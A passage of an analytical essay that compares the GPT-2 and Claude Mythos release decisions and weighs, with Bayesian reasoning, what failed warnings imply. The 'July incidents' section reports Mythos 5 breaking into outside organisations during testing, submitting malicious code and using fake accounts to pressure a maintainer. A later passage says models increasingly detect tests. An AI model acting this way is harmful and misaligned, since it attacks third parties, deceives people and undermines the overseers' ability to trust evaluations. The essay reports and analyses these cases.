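| This model or successors? | Large language models in general | This model, and similar ones that other developers would soon have |
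| How likely? | "Imagine"; no figure | "Could be severe"; no figure |
| By when? | No date | Spread of the ability "not long" away; no date for attacks |
| Evidence offered | Hand-picked samples of text, scores on language tests | Vulnerabilities, exploits, a comparison with an earlier model |
| Terms of wider release | A review of the strategy in six months | Safeguards that block dangerous outputs; no standard or date |

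Anthropic answered the questions about likelihood and timing no better than OpenAI had. If there had been no attacks by Christmas, Anthropic's defenders could have said that the patches had worked or that the danger was still to come. But its claim that the ability would spread soon was testable and has held up. Within ten days, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a cybersecurity model it also withheld from the general public.

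The two warnings differ most in their evidence. Carlini and colleagues wrote that "the threat is not hypothetical", whereas OpenAI in 2019 had listed misuses it could imagine. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which makes the fullest comparison of the two cases, also treats this as the main difference. GPT-2 wrote passable text at best, while Mythos Preview found real flaws in software that people had reviewed for decades.

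OpenAI released GPT-2's weights, but Anthropic kept those of Mythos Preview, so the argument that nobody can undo a release is weaker here. Anthropic could still say that cutting off a customer after a break-in doesn't return the stolen data.

As in 2019, the phrase "too dangerous to release" came from other people, and it doesn't appear in the Glasswing announcement. Others also added claims that Anthropic had not made. According to one viral story, Mythos had hacked the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced the story to a senator's description of an exercise in which the agency used Mythos to probe its own networks.

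### "Scare, hype, release"

Gary Marcus, who had supported California's AI safety bill in 2024, was fairly generous at first. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he credited Anthropic with "some admirable restraint". He suspected that the danger was smaller than it sounded, and relayed a friend's view that governments should oversee releases because nobody could separate real concern from marketing.

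By June, Marcus had lost patience. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had co-written the 2019 announcement before going on to Anthropic, and accused them of using the same strategy for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." Marcus also noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April announcement.

The overlap is real, though none of the three is among the 26 people who signed the technical post on Mythos Preview. It also doesn't show why they warned again, since people who had learned that fear brings attention would do so, and so would people who had worried about misuse in 2019 and left to start a company with safety as its purpose. Critics can fairly say that this group tends to warn early, and Clark has admitted that he and his colleagues misjudged when GPT-2's harms would arrive, but that record does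 not affect whether OpenBSD contained a bug.

The evidence on Anthropic's financial incentives is mixed. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing by June, but 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argued that it was losing billions in revenue by withholding the model. Both can be true, since a company can give up sales for two months and end up with a higher share price. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity".

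Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a more technical criticism. In a press interview that the AI Now Institute reproduced, Khlaaf said that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools or published its false-positive rate, meaning how often it reports a flaw that isn't there. Khlaaf added that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while stopping experts from checking its claims. EFF had made a similar objection in 2019, when it complained that only OpenAI could judge GPT-2, and the objection was a good one on the day of the announcement. The false-positive rate matters because a tool that finds a thousand real flaws is very helpful if it also reports a hundred false ones, but nearly useless if it reports a million.

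In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie agreed that the public had seen only a highlight reel. They cited research on similar models in which the ones that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible bugs in code that had already been fixed. They still called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". Schneier was more critical in the later *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said the common belief that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models was "just not true".

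Other critics questioned whether Anthropic's claims could be trusted. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* reported that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page technical document Anthropic published with the model contains no count of vulnerabilities. The "thousands" appear only in the announcement and the red team's post. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, proposed discounting almost entirely any claim an AI company makes about its own model, and suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few tests. Discounting such claims is reasonable when the company's word is the only evidence, but evidence about Mythos soon came from outside Anthropic as well.

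### What outsiders found

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, checked one of the claims the same day. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he reported that OpenBSD had issued a fix for the flaw on 25 March and that the surrounding code was indeed about 27 years old. He accepted that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz" but expected the caution to be warranted in this case.

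Willison also quoted two maintainers of important open-source software. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel said AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices, said he was spending hours a day on them. Neither was talking about Mythos, which almost nobody outside Anthropic could use yet. Their comments support the claim that AI had become good at finding flaws, but slightly weaken the claim that Mythos was special.

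The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, had early access to Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Martin compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Because of these limits, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

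The AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI reported that it finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first in three of ten, the same as the version of Mythos Preview that AISI originally tested.

That match led some people to say Mythos was nothing special, since GPT-5.5 had launched without a cyber catastrophe. In June, the research group Epoch AI examined this claim in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them measuring exploit building, into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.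 Some comparisons that showed a tie had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch was much less sure of a large gain in finding vulnerabilities. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, including $100 million of free use from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. So Schneier's "just not true" is defensible for finding flaws, where Epoch could not show a large gain, but wrong for exploiting them.

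Stenberg's experience with curl fits this. He signed up for access to Mythos but never got it, so someone else ran it on curl and sent him a report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, his team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Critics often quote this but tend to leave out two other things he wrote. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, which left fewer flaws for Mythos to find, and AI tools in general were significantly better at finding flaws than anything before them. By late May his team was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife had begun to worry about the hours he was working.

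### How many of the flaws were real, and how many got fixed

Anthropic published its first figures on 22 May and has updated them since. The May count of reports and patches comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the other May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update. The November column comes from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of its findings in open-source software.

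| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The columns aren't exactly comparable, because the May checks covered only findings the model rated high or critical, and the November totals cover every Claude model, not just Mythos. Still, the figures largely address Khlaaf's point about false alarms. Outside security firms judged more than nine in ten of the findings they checked to be real, compared with one in five for curl, though curl was an unusually hard case and supplied only five findings.

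Anthropic defines "real" generously, however, counting bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers think too unimportant to fix. About 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers with no outside check. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, compared the severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings critical or high, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3% of the same findings. At that time, Anthropic's own ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Garrity still called such tools incredibly valuable.

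Anthropic's April claim of thousands of serious vulnerabilities was roughly right about the number but overstated their severity. By May, the outside firms and Anthropic had confirmed 1,094 vulnerabilities as high or critical after checking fewer than a third of the candidates, so "thousands" looks right even if many of the remaining candidates prove less serious. Anthropic's commercial partners, whose findings are not in the table, reported more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

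Fixing the flaws has been slower than finding them. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November. David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, had predicted this in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying that his profession had never had trouble finding vulnerabilities and already had many that nobody fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

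This matters for the original warning because attackers do much of their damage with flaws that are already public. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and that many machines stay unpatched for some time. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that Mythos Preview could build an exploit for a newly published flaw in hours, a job that used to take weeks. Finding more flaws therefore makes software safer only if people install the patches quickly.

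### The June release

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. On 9 June, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Marcus wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door".

Anthropic's release was narrower than that suggests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Anthropic passes questions about cybersecurity or biology from Fable 5 to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model without some of these safeguards, only to selected organisations. In October it opened a three-level access scheme for qualifying security professionals.

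In November 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model that it had held back in February. In June 2026 Anthropic sold its model to the public but still withheld the ability it had warned about, so "too dangerous in April, fine in June" is inaccurate. Marcus has a better point about the timing. Anthropic's May post promised a general release "in the near future", so the safeguards may have been nearly ready. But blocking a whole subject is a crude measure that Anthropic could presumably have adopted in April, which would have given the public the rest of the model two months earlier. The block also protects people only if users can't get round it, and they have got round many such blocks before.

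### The July incidents

Anthropic's April warning was about people misusing a model, but in July models did harm, or tried to, without anybody asking them to. ABC News reported that Mythos 5 was one of three Anthropic models that broke into other organisations during testing. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

In a separate incident, during a July test at AISI, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The testers had left the model's internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. When they replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. In its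 own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

These incidents support the claim about ability, since a model that attacks a real project can evidently do more than pass exercises, but they don't show that criminals were using Mythos. The testers had also switched off safeguards that a customer of Fable 5 would have faced.

### The autumn attacks

The harm Anthropic named increased in the autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy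 regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and that AI may have played a part in many of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

It is hard to trace any of this to Mythos-class models. The British agency said that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The open models can't include Mythos, because Anthropic has not published its weights. Resold access could in principle include a Mythos-class model, but Fable 5 refuses this kind of work, and Anthropic had vetted the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Stolen access to an ordinary Claude or GPT model is more likely.

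Anthropic reported in 2025, before Mythos, that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used an earlier Claude model against about 30 companies and government agencies. The timing of the rise is only weak evidence of a link to Fable 5, because it began about three months after the model came out and open models also improved in that time.

Glasswing may have contributed indirectly to the autumn break-ins. Its partners published many more patches than usual, and an attacker with a cheap model could study them and target anyone slow to install them. Investigators could test this by checking how many of the break-ins used flaws that Glasswing had uncovered. Until somebody does, the attacks are evidence that AI is making hacking cheaper, as Anthropic had said, but not that withholding Mythos was necessary.

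They don't show that the restriction was unnecessary either. Attackers mostly relied on other tools, which might mean that Mythos would have added little or that the restriction kept it away from them. The British agency's remark that good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks supports the first explanation for well-run organisations, but it is less reassuring for a hospital with old computers and nobody to update them.

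### From hacking to extinction

In September the argument moved to a much larger harm, human extinction, which Jacob Coxon warned of when he left Anthropic. Within days, Evan Hubinger gave his 10% estimate and Dario Amodei warned about agents seizing the internet. On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

Critics of these warnings pointed to the industry's earlier ones. Jones's October essay *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* doesn't name GPT-2 or Mythos, but it accuses the industry of having "previous", a British expression for a criminal record, and treats each new alarm as more of the same criti-hype. Trump and Jones dismissed the warnings in similar ways but wanted opposite policies. A few weeks later Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Jones wants strict rules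 and says that AI companies stand in the way of them.

GPT-2 and Mythos are weak evidence about the extinction warnings, because OpenAI's list was about fake text and Anthropic's April warning was about hackers. Finding that every vulnerability Mythos reported was real and critical would not confirm Hubinger's estimate, and finding that they were all imaginary would weaken it only to the extent that both depend on the judgement of people at the same company.

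The warnings also differ in how far anyone can check them. Khlaaf, who criticized Anthropic for leaving out the numbers on Mythos, said in a September remark collected by the AI Now Institute that scientific claims "require falsifiability", because people must be able to prove or disprove them. The claim about Mythos partly met that standard, and by November outsiders had tested much of it. Jones complained that Coxon offered no evidence and little detail about how extinction would happen. The same complaint would be unfair to Carlini and colleagues. Jones's own essay names AI attacks on critical infrastructure as a serious risk, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave in April for holding Mythos back.

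## What a harm that did not appear says about present warnings

Marcus and Jones both argue that because people in the AI industry have raised alarms before and the disaster did not come, the next alarm deserves less belief. A failed warning does count against whoever gave it. How much it counts can be calculated, and the answer ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, depending mainly on how likely the speaker said the harm was.

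### Two kinds of warner

Suppose a stranger warns of a 10% chance of harm, and no harm appears. The stranger may be a reliable warner, who gives accurate odds, so that harm follows about one in ten of her 10% warnings, or an empty alarmist, whose warnings sound the same but are never followed by harm. The listener initially considers the two equally likely.

Suppose there are 200 such strangers, 100 of each kind. Harm follows the warnings of 10 reliable warners and no alarmists, which leaves 190 people whose warnings no harm followed. Of these, 90 are reliable, or 47%, so the listener's belief that a stranger is reliable falls by less than three points from 50%. If the warning had meant a 90% chance of harm, only 10 of the 110 people left would be reliable, and that belief would fall to 9%.

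This follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The probability that no harm appears is 0.9 if the stranger is a reliable warner who said 10%, and 1 if she is an alarmist, so the ratio is 0.9. For a 90% warning, the ratio is 0.1. The listener multiplies the starting odds by the ratio, so after the 10% warning even odds become 0.9 to 1, which is again a 47% chance that she is reliable.

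Each further warning that is not followed by harm multiplies the odds again, as long as the warnings are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Five independent warnings of a 10% chance of harm, none followed by harm, multiply the odds by about 0.59 and lower belief to 37%.

| Chance of harm that the warning meant | Belief after one quiet outcome | Belief after five independent ones |
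|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 37% |
| 30% | 41% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% |
| 70% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.001% |

If a forecaster puts the chance of harm at 10% each time, it takes about 22 failed warnings to damage their credibility as much as one failed warning at 90%. So the complaint that people "have been wrong again and again" is strong only if they were confident each time.

The calculation counts a quiet outcome slightly too heavily against the warner, because even an alarmist is sometimes right by chance. If harm follows 1% of an alarmist's warnings, the probability that the stranger is reliable is 48% after a quiet outcome, instead of 47%, and 91% if the harm appears. When the harm is unlikely, its absence is therefore much weaker evidence about the warner than its occurrence.

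A critic who counts GPT-2 as four failed warnings, one for each misuse on OpenAI's list, is also mostly counting the same failure repeatedly. Spammers, impostors and propagandists all had the same reason not to use GPT-2, because somebody had to check what it wrote. LLaMA adds some evidence, but it was another text generator, so it isn't a fully separate test.

The starting odds matter more than any of this. Somebody who already distrusted AI companies and began at 20% would fall to 18% after one failed 10% warning, so most of the gap between that person and a believer existed before GPT-2.

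### A warning with no number in it

OpenAI wrote only that it could "imagine" the misuses. A critic can take this to mean 90% and end up at 9%, while a defender can take it to mean 10% and end up at 47%, and both calculate correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* explains that when people disagree on the likelihoods, the rules for weighing evidence still hold for each person, but each result depends on that person's own numbers.

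OpenAI's conduct narrows the choice a little. When it published the second model in May 2019, it judged the risk of misuse to be higher than the smallest model's but "substantially lower than that of 1.5B". A company that put large-scale misuse at 90% would hardly have promised to reconsider within six months or admitted that it was unsure of its decision. But Clark recalled that the team had seen the harms as "imminent and significant", which sounds closer to 70%. A reading between 25% and 50% seems fair, and it would lower belief in OpenAI by 7 to 17 points.

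People did carry out all four misuses with later models, so the cry-wolf argument is too simple when it treats GPT-2 as a non-event. Clark described himself, roughly, as right about what people would do, too early about when, and too worried about how much it would matter. The record from 2019 to 2026 fits that description. A listener who agrees has reason to take the next warning from the same people seriously, but to expect the harm to come later and be smaller than they predict. One case can't show how much later or smaller.

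### What could carry the lesson forward

Mowshowitz worried about people who conclude that OpenAI looked silly without understanding exactly why its decision was a mistake. That reason determines which later warnings the mistake affects. A present warning could be connected to one from 2019 or 2023 if it comes from the same people, uses the same way of judging or the same kind of evidence, or describes the same mechanism of harm.

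Marcus stresses that the same people are behind the GPT-2 warning and present ones, which is true of Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark. But Geoffrey Hinton and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had no part in the GPT-2 announcement, so its failures do not count against their warnings. If people are judged by their records, everyone's record has to count. Howard, who later became a prominent defender of open models, gave a warning in 2019 that went further than OpenAI's. Hugh Zhang, a sceptic, thought none of GPT-2's published samples good enough for direct misuse, but within months readers asked by Cornell rated its best stories about as credible as the *New York Times*.

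The way of judging links the 2019 warnings to present ones better than the people involved do, because a bad habit of reasoning can spread through a whole field. Clark traced the 2019 mistake to imagining an abuser with OpenAI's own skill and money. Carlini and colleagues at least looked at less skilled users. They reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious software flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. But these engineers worked at an AI company, with free use of its best model and colleagues they could ask for help. Predicting what criminals would do with the model from what people could do with it was still a matter of judgement in 2026, as it had been in 2019.

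The mechanism of harm has changed more. GPT-2 made text easier to produce, but this changed little because propagandists were short of readers, not text. Intruders can exploit a hole in the target's software without persuading anyone. They are short of working exploits and unpatched machines, and Mythos Preview makes exploits much easier to produce. The lesson from 2019 that still applies is to ask whether AI has made easier the part that was holding people back. It mostly hadn't for fake news and partly has for hacking, though the autumn attacks suggest that poor security mattered more than any shortage of exploits.

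The warnings differ most in their evidence. OpenAI described uses it could imagine, while Anthropic described capabilities it had measured and others could measure again. Measured claims can be wrong, but outsiders can find out by how much. By April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if this held for the rest, there would be thousands more serious flaws. Software maintainers later rated far fewer of the findings as serious than the model had, so it is now publicly known that the April figure was too high.

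Carlini and colleagues also promised to publish the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. No item in OpenAI's 2019 list had such a deadline.

Newport found a closer precedent than GPT-2 for critics of the Mythos decision. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it said that its security team had used the model to find more than 500 unknown, exploitable flaws, some of them decades old. The Mythos announcement was almost the same, with "thousands" in place of 500. On one well-known cybersecurity test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos scored 83.1%, a gain but not a dramatic one. So Anthropic had already presented the same kind of evidence, about the same mechanism of harm, for a model it sold to the public without a catastrophe.

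This is a good argument, and much better than the one about GPT-2. Its weakness is that Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them, while Mythos Preview could do both. The public release of Opus 4.6 shows that a company can sell a model that finds flaws without causing a disaster, but it doesn't show what happens when the model can also exploit them.

| Present claim | Same people as in 2019? | Same way of judging? | Same mechanism? | Same kind of evidence? |
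|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI propaganda will swing elections | Mostly not | Often, when people reason from cheap text to changed minds | Yes | No; there are now real campaigns, mostly with small effects |
| Models like Mythos will make cyberattacks worse | Three of Anthropic's founders | Partly, in the step from ability to use | No | No; tests and confirmed flaws |
| Open models will help novices make biological weapons | Mostly not | Partly | No | No; trials with mixed results |
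| AI could escape control or kill everyone | Dario Amodei, but not Hinton or Coxon | Partly; people reason about systems that do not exist yet | No | Closest to 2019, though the July break-ins add something |

The GPT-2 case is most relevant to the first claim. It is somewhat relevant to the last, because anyone reasoning about a future system has to imagine a good deal, and OpenAI's staff did that badly in 2019. But AI propagandists failed because they lacked readers, and that is not evidence about whether people could keep control of a very capable AI.

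### The defenders' excuses

Defenders of old warnings have explanations for the missing harm, and each one predicts something that we can look for.

A predicted harm sometimes fails to appear because the caution worked. Programmers spent years before 2000 repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and when January passed quietly, many people decided that the danger had been invented. Anyone who doubts that it was real can still look at the repaired programs. If caution had prevented misuse of GPT-2, misuse should have risen once the protection ended, and it did not. By August 2019 OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and it released its own in November. Solaiman and colleagues also hoped that the delay would give the public time to get used to mistrusting what it read. Nobody measured whether that happened,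 and the readers in Cornell's surveys that year were not very mistrustful. Caution cannot explain the absence of harm from LLaMA, since Meta's restrictions lasted a week.

Another excuse is that the harm happened out of sight. Its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose that OpenAI's monitoring had an 80% chance of catching amateurs who misused GPT-2 and a 10% chance of catching governments, and that we start with a 50% chance that each group was misusing it. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 17% for amateurs but only to 47% for governments. These figures are invented, but they reflect the limits Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged in their search.

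A government may well have used GPT-2 quietly, but that is much less than the flood of fake news people feared. Somebody would have noticed that within seven years, and any harm that stayed hidden so long was probably small.

People who defend caution about LLaMA can make more use of the excuse that harm went unnoticed, because nobody logs what people do on their own computers. CopyCop had been adding sites for months before Recorded Future described CopyCop's private Llama models. Yet people making sexual images also worked at home, and the results came to light quickly, because the images had to reach other people to do most of their damage. With open weights, usually only the choice of model stays hidden. The excuse therefore explains why nobody can say how much of today's fraud comes from open models, but it gives no reason to think that a large amount of fraud has gone unnoticed.

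A third excuse is that the harm was only late, and for GPT-2 the evidence supports it. People now commit all four misuses, some of them on a large scale. But this defends the forecast, not the decision to withhold GPT-2, because the spam and fake articles of 2025 came from models that OpenAI could not have stopped by withholding it. The excuse also needs a time limit, since otherwise anyone could call any failed forecast late. Clark set one when he forecast usable propaganda tools in "one or two years," and he was fairly accurate.

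Some of what people warned about when LLaMA was released did happen, but late. Jeffrey Ladish's forecast about spam came true within about two years, but nobody has traced the spam to LLaMA, so it doesn't support the accompanying forecast about open weights.

The last excuse is that only stronger models are capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI made this kind of claim when it said the 1.5B model carried substantially more risk than the 355M one. When the larger model came out, nobody found an increase in misuse. Later models did become convenient enough for abuse to spread, as it did after ChatGPT. But models have improved enormously since 2019 and the propaganda they generate still persuades few people, so this excuse hardly works any more for mass persuasion.

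For the warnings about LLaMA's successors, saying that the danger lay in later models isn't really an excuse, because Gopal and colleagues said in advance that the models of 2023 had probably not reached the dangerous level. Their claim has not been settled. In hacking, tests have shown a threshold, with a harmless model coming before a dangerous one. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, quotes the AI Security Institute's statement that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". Mythos Preview then finished a 32-step attack.

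People who defend a warning after the harm fails to appear can say that the model was not yet capable enough to cause it. That explanation loses credibility if they raise the capability threshold after every release without the predicted harm. Naming a test, and the score at which they expect the harm, before the next model comes out would prevent that.

### What would count against a warning

In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, warned a congressional hearing about sabotage by Japanese Americans. A questioner pointed out that there had been none. According to Read the Sequences, a website that hosts Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and that Americans were being lulled into false security. The government later interned more than 100,000 people.

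Warren's argument was unjust, and it also got the probabilities wrong. He would surely have taken a bombed railway as evidence of a plot, so the absence of such attacks had to be evidence against a plot, if only weak evidence. Suppose that plotters would have had a 30% chance of striking in the eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor. Eleven quiet weeks would then lower a 50% belief in the plot to 41%. However patient the plotters were, the quiet could not have raised that belief, because quiet is at least as likely without a plot as with one.

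Treating a passed safety test as proof that an AI model is deceptive repeats Warren's mistake. Leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. But if a well-behaved model passes a test 95% of the time and a deceptive one that recognises the test passes 90% of the time, a pass still counts very slightly in the model's favour.

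Critics object that a warning no outcome can refute tells people nothing. They are right about such warnings, because a warning that fits every possible result gives no reason to expect one over another. OpenAI's 2019 list came close to this, since the company never said what would count against the warning. OpenAI handled the release better than it worded the list, because each stage depended on something that could have gone either way. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change the plan to publish the largest model. Neither appeared, and OpenAI published it.

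A warning with a low probability is different from an empty one. If a listener were 50% confident in Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate of extinction, ten quiet years would lower that confidence only to 47%. Waiting is therefore a poor test of his estimate, and a dangerous one if he is right. But forecasters can also be judged on smaller predictions. Out of 50 independent forecasts at 10%, about five should come true, and the chance that none does is about 0.5%, so a forecaster with that record would have shown poor judgement.

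We can also say now what should weaken particular warnings:

- *Cyberattacks.* Suppose that anyone can download an open-weight model as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, and after a year break-ins have risen no faster than before. That would count heavily against Anthropic's April warning.
- *Biological weapons.* A trial like Hong's with several times as many novices and the best models of 2027 could find that AI makes almost no difference in the laboratory. That would count against the claim that models turn novices into weapon makers, though not against the claim that they help experts.
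- *Agents seizing the internet.* If nothing happens by September 2027, when Dario Amodei's conditional warning runs out, his defenders can point to Anthropic's pause and say that companies did put more time into safeguards. He could still make the warning testable by saying how much extra work would be enough.

### Whether the caution was sensible beforehand

A precaution can be wise even if the warning behind it turns out to be false, like carrying an umbrella on a day that stays dry. American courts have a rule for judging precautions, which Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) quote in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the size of the loss, using the probability a reasonable person would have given before the accident.

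Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that releasing a model immediately will cause $40 million of damage. Waiting six months would cost users $500,000 in lost benefits but halve the chance of damage by giving people time to prepare. The delay lowers the expected loss by 2.5% of $40 million, or $1 million, which is twice what it costs. Yet if the developer waits, no damage follows in 39 cases out of 40, and the delay then looks like a mistake.

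Now suppose that others will copy the model within weeks, so that waiting lowers the chance of damage only from 5% to 4.5%. The delay is then worth $200,000 and costs $500,000, which makes it a bad decision even if the damage later happens.

The strongest argument against delaying GPT-2's full release was how easily others could copy the model, which people could estimate in February 2019, rather than the lack of visible harm afterward. The most useful opinions are those people gave before anyone knew the result. Howard, for example, made the case for release because it had received little thoughtful attention, though he was unsure whether release was right. The delay seems to have been a close call in February and harder to defend by late August, when a copy of the full model was public.

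People judge decisions about precautions badly once they know how things turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski had 76 Stanford students listen to recordings about a city that could hire an operator to watch a drawbridge for winter floods. One group heard the evidence before any flood and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard the same evidence presented as a trial after a flood had ruined a bakery, and decided whether the city should have hired one. Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the first group would have hired the operator, while 56.9% of the others thought the city should have. A judge's instruction to beware of hindsight and consider other ways things might have gone made no significant difference.

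This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) summarises Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiments as showing "creeping determinism", a growing sense that whatever happened was bound to happen. The evidence for the bias is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 people, and two failures. Rubin, who writes about research methods, quotes a 2026 study that concluded psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is.

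The drawbridge experiment also reverses the GPT-2 case, because the city skipped a precaution and disaster followed, whereas OpenAI took one and no disaster followed. Research on outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result, is closer to the GPT-2 case. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described decisions and their results to people who knew everything the decision-maker had known, and found that the results affected how people rated the decisions. That first experiment had only 20 participants.

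Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated an earlier experiment with 692 people. Each person read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life, but that killed 8% of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. Everyone rated the decision to operate, which was the same in every version. Ratings were higher when the operation succeeded, by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, a large gap for a psychology experiment. Even people who said the outcome shouldn't count rated the decision higher when the patient did well.

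Results still matter. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, discusses a case in which a policeman shot a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. Most of the judges refused to let the jury hear that he was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters thought it could help the jury judge what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer's account. The essay supports using such evidence and says its weight depends on how much more likely the outcome would be if one side's account were true than if the other's were.

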